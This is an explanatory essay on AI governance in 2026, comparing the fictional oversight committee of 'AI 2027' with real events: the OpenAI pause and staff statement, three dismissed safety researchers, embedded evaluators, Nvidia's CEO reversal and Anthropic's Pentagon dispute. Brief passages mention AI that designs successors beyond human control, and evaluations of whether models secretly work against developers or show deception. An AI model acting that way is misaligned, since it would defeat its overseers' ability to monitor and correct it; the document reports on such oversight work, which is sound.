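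The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build such tools. They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and that the companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

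In 2023, OpenAI's staff had made their demand to four directors who could grant it in an afternoon, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft if the directors refused. The signatories of 2026, by contrast, threatened nothing and wanted something no employer could have given them. Google DeepMind, for example, cannot set up an international system for checking that other companies have slowed down, even if its entire staff signs a letter. Signing was also fairly safe once a chief executive and two chief scientists had done so, which makes the number of names weaker evidence of how strongly people felt.

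Nolan reports that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Their argument applies to a slowdown long enough to change who is ahead. OpenAI's August pause doesn't contradict it, because a company can stop for two weeks to secure its machines without losing much to a competitor. Altman accepted much of the experts' argument in November, when he called for shared safety standards and said that it would be "very bad" if the companies treated the next four years like the last four.

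OpenAI did not mention the statement among its reasons for the August pause. The July incident had alarmed managers and employees, so a statement and a pause would probably have followed within weeks of each other even if neither led to the other. At most, OpenAI's managers learned from the signatures that many of the people who had to carry out a pause would support it.

### The three dismissed researchers

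On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". Denver7's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company was defending itself against their accusation that it had fired them because it put corporate interests before safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, adds that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason for dismissing them was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately while working with an outside organisation on safety. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the information was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they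 had permission to share.

The dispute shows how much the power of OpenAI's staff in 2023 depended on their numbers. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, and the company could not have trained or run its models without them, whereas three people could leave or lose their jobs without delaying any model. But safety researchers know things that outsiders need to judge a pause or a release, and Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals may discourage the researchers' former colleagues from speaking openly to outside evaluators. If he is right, the dismissals could affect later decisions about models even though the company's work went on.

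### Embedded evaluators

The researchers' complaint is partly about Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access in the week he left. He writes that when he asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", nobody had a good answer.

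On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of such evaluations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
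| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are fairly strong. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. The evaluators will also see unreleased models and records of earlier behaviour, which outsiders rarely see.

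Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but does not think they fulfil Altman's pledge, and all three dismissed researchers agree with him. The evaluators do not have access to OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. OpenAI says the agreements meet commitments it made in a voluntary accord with the White House, but does not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. It also points out that the industry has no standard yet for such evaluations. A first phase can reasonably be narrow, and OpenAI and Transluce already plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

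None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For example, METR might find signs of deception in the largest training run, but it would not have to determine whether OpenAI should have paused that run under the Preparedness Framework, or whether a pause OpenAI announced had taken place.

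## What government backing adds to a small group's decision

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could pause only their own work, and outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has the support of the President, who can give orders to other companies and uses that power to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five American rivals. Real officials have also pressured AI companies, most openly Anthropic in February 2026 and the chipmaker Nvidia in November.

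### The Defense Production Act

The President in the story relies on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets a president require companies to fill orders for national defence before their other orders. It also lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them when they are scarce. Other parts let the government subsidise production and demand information from industry.

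In 2020 Trump used the priority power to direct General Motors to build ventilators. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the information power to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

An order under the act could plausibly make a rival's datacentre run the government's jobs first. On a bolder reading, the allocation power might let the President decide who may use the country's AI chips. But the act has no clause for closing a research project, so the President would have to stop one by leaving the five companies too few chips to train on. He couldn't seize the chips on his own authority either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and a year later Congress let the act's seizure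 power lapse.

The five companies would therefore have good grounds to sue, though none does in the story. A lawsuit might not save them anyway, because OpenBrain reaches superintelligence six months after the committee's vote. Unless a judge suspended the order almost at once, the companies would get their chips back too late to compete.

The priority power does not cover employment contracts. Even a president who wanted to help OpenAI's directors in 2023 could not have used it to keep 770 people in their jobs. The exception would matter much less in *AI 2027*, where getting the compute also means getting most of the workforce.

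Nobody in government seems to have tried to help or oppose OpenAI's directors. The exhibits and testimony from *Musk v. Altman* show employees, investors and Microsoft pressing the board, but no officials. Britain's competition regulator began its inquiry afterwards, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California set their conditions two years later. Both attorneys general might have had grounds to step in sooner, but the crisis ended before such an office would normally have sent its first request for documents.

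### Eleven days at Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train and run AI models. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993 and still ran it, told employees in early November 2026 that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Press reports linked him to Alice Huang (no relation), who was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, the Justice Department said on 12 November that it had not reached a conclusion about her.

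The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) reports that neither the company's filing nor its press release gave a reason. Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim CEO. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return. According to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), Jones told investors a few hours later that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". On Sunday 22 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

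On Friday the New York Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with Chinese intelligence for more than a year, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% to $125.53, about half their October record. The Tech Portal's *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that more than 180,000 people had signed an open letter for Jensen Huang's return and that, according to Semafor, some directors had also kept pushing for it.

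Before leaving to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump had hinted that he would not object to Huang's return. Once home, he said he wanted Huang to apologise and go back to work, and he asked Vice President JD Vance to help settle the matter with the board, according to the New York Times reporting that Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I made the deal'* summarises. The administration was divided at first, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted Nvidia to look outside the company for a successor.

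### Trump's account and the board's

TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* quotes what Trump told CNBC after the announcement: "I spoke to them, let me put it that way. And I convinced them." He also said the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

The board's account is more modest. NVIDIA announced that discussions with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour and ability to lead. It added that they had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. It named no officials and did not mention pressure.

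In both versions, the government gave the directors assurances about security and the directors relied on them. The versions differ on whether Trump's intervention decided the matter. Semafor reported that he joined the board meeting by phone. Trump would not confirm this. He said only that he was "represented at the board", according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board*. Nvidia's announcement does not mention a call.

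Huang has denied that the president pressured the board. He had left the board by then, so he is not the best witness to what its members heard. He told senators on 3 December that he had spoken to Trump twice and Vance once between his resignation and his return. He said Vance offered the directors access to officials who could reassure them about security. IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* notes that this does not establish whether Vance contacted the directors himself, though Representative Ro Khanna says Huang told lawmakers that Vance did.

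Trump gave the market some of the credit, saying it was easy to persuade the directors once the share price started dropping, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, thought the board "had no choice". But the directors had turned Huang down on the 17th, when the petition was already circulating and the shares had lost more than 16%. The steeper fall and the White House campaign both came later, at almost the same time, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

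The assurances were probably the most useful thing the government had to offer, because they addressed an objection that neither investors nor employees could. Their basis is less clear. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. But a person can be a security risk without breaking any law, and the directors had not finished their own investigation into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. Representative Gregory Meeks said in the Associated Press article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* that, by Huang's account, federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about the matter. If so, the government may have lacked evidence partly because investigators had not asked the company for any.

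Reports give several motives for Trump's campaign to reinstate Huang. Trump said that the stock market's fall had "probably" influenced him and that he could imagine China inviting Huang to run Huawei, a Chinese competitor. IBTimes UK's *Trump and JD Vance Lobbied NVIDIA to Reinstate Jensen Huang* cites Politico's sources, who said that Trump and Vance valued Huang's support for open-source AI, which other companies can adapt and run themselves. If those sources are right, the White House cared who ran Nvidia partly because of the kind of AI its chief would promote. That would make the case more like stories in which a few people redirect AI than Altman's dismissal was, though nobody has shown that Huang's return changed any model.

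### How the two reversals differ

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | Four directors dismissed him | He resigned and the board accepted |
| Time from decision to reversal | Five days | Eleven days |
| Who pressed for his return | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | The president, the vice president, investors and supporters |
| What staff did | Nearly all signed a letter threatening to leave | Many signed a petition |
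| Money at stake | A private share sale at a valuation of $86 billion | A public share price that had halved since October |
| What happened to the directors | Three of the four who dismissed him left | All ten stayed |

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it publicly accused him of not being candid, so his return implied that the directors had been wrong about him or could not enforce their decision. Nvidia's directors had only accepted a resignation. They could explain a reinstatement by saying that they had since talked to Huang and learned more from the government. Jones made that harder for himself by ruling out a reinstatement on the 17th. He could have said only that the search for a successor had begun.

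Nvidia's staff mattered less than OpenAI's. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that many current and former employees signed the petition and that workers cheered Huang's return. But the petition had 180,000 signatures, several times Nvidia's workforce, so most must have come from outsiders, who couldn't put pressure on the board by refusing to work. Nobody reported a threat of mass resignation or an offer from another company to hire all the staff.

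The stock market put some of the pressure on Nvidia's directors that the staff letter had put on OpenAI's board in 2023. Nvidia's directors could watch the share price all day, while OpenAI had no public share price, so its employees and investors could only guess what Altman's departure would cost them. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the Monday of Huang's return, to $165.05, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 4.7%. Nvidia's shareholders can also vote directors out, a power OpenAI's investors didn't have.

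Huang did not get back everything he had before. Jones remained chair, although Nvidia had previously had no full-time chair, and the directors continued their investigation. They also kept the National Security and Export Control Committee, which they had set up on 17 November with only independent directors as members. At both OpenAI and Nvidia, the chief executive returned while an investigation was still open. A new board oversaw OpenAI's investigation, whereas the Nvidia directors who reinstated Huang are also responsible for investigating the reports about him.

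They also promised to hire a chief compliance officer, but this concession became weaker within a week. Under the 23 November announcement, the officer would report to a committee of directors, but by 30 November the officer was to report to the board and to Huang. An officer who found that Nvidia had broken export rules would then have to tell one of the people whose decisions were in question.

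The reversal may not be final. Senators from both parties attacked Huang's testimony on 3 December and talked of subpoenaing the directors. In Reuters' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*, John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, said the directors would most likely dismiss Huang, although this would go against what they had decided days earlier. Trump still backed Huang but told Republicans to do what they wanted. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that "the buck stops with the board", which is hard to reconcile with the president's claim to have made the deal himself.

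### Chips during Huang's absence

Huang's departure had no visible effect on the supply of chips. When he resigned, Jones said he expected the product roadmap to continue "without interruption". Nvidia reported record quarterly sales of $115.8 billion on 17 November and raised its forecast for the following year. The sales came before the resignation, but the forecast suggests the company expected no disruption. Customers order AI chips many months ahead, so eleven days without Huang would hardly affect deliveries noticeably.

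One thing did change while Huang was away. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), Kress said on the earnings call that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, although it had licences to ship them. The day before the call, the Commerce Department had announced rules against using advanced chips remotely through datacentres abroad, and officials had disclosed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Export controls and suspected smuggling are likelier explanations for the halt than the change of chief executive.

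The government kept up this pressure after helping Huang get his job back. On the day he returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its entity list, so American companies now need a licence to sell to it and will probably not get one. A week later, Nvidia said it would require customers to use software that tracks its chips. These measures could change who trains large models, and where, far more than Huang's absence did.

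### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic already supplied Claude, including for classified work, to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the dispute with Anthropic, officials wanted to change the terms so that the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

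Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to accept. The day before the deadline, Dario Amodei wrote in a public statement that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. He refused to give up the exceptions.

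Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the act that Friday. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The label is meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems, and the government had previously reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Other defence contractors therefore had to ask whether they could keep using Claude in their military work.

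Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly disagreeing with it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. For the time being Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts.

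The pressure changed who supplied the Defense Department more than it changed Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening the deadline expired. It accepted the phrase about lawful purposes and said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After critics said the wording was too loose, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. The department found a replacement within hours, but its use of the model is still limited if OpenAI describes the contract correctly.

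The fictional government gets its committee by amending OpenBrain's contract, but Anthropic refused to amend its own. The Trump administration could punish the refusal severely, but a court could limit the punishment, and Anthropic kept training and selling its models. To impose a committee on an unwilling company, a president would have to go further, and the one law that Hegseth's department threatened to use for that purpose has never been tested in that way.

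### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Seven months earlier, Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force.

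The Defense Department had given Anthropic a specific demand, a deadline and a penalty. The accord has none of these, which presumably made it easier to sign. It may still have some influence, since OpenAI cited the accord when letting in outside evaluators that November. But nobody can hold a company to it. When Nvidia, a signatory, gave its future compliance officer a second boss, the accord provided no way to object.

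### Leaders, uses and speed

The Trump administration has intervened most openly in decisions about who runs a company, though it has not always got the result it first demanded. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel, another American chipmaker, to dismiss its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, because of his investments in Chinese companies. Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct* reports that Satya Nadella and Huang were among the executives who vouched for Tan. Trump met Tan and changed his mind, and the government soon announced it was taking a 10% stake in Intel. Trump's influence is easiest to see where powerful people in the industry were on the same side, as with Huang, when Trump wanted what many investors already wanted and the board gave way.

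US officials have also tried to change how the military may use AI models. They could drop a supplier and damage its business, but as of spring 2026 they had not been able to make Anthropic accept their terms. The federal government has not publicly ordered any US company to train its models faster or slower.

Among real policies, export controls come closest to government control over the speed of AI development. Since 2022 they have limited which American chips Chinese companies can buy, in part to slow China's progress in AI, though the Trump administration has also licensed some sales. The controls can affect how far ahead American companies are, and so how much time they would have for a slowdown like the committee's. The President in the story also tells American companies who may train a frontier model, which no real president has yet tried to do.
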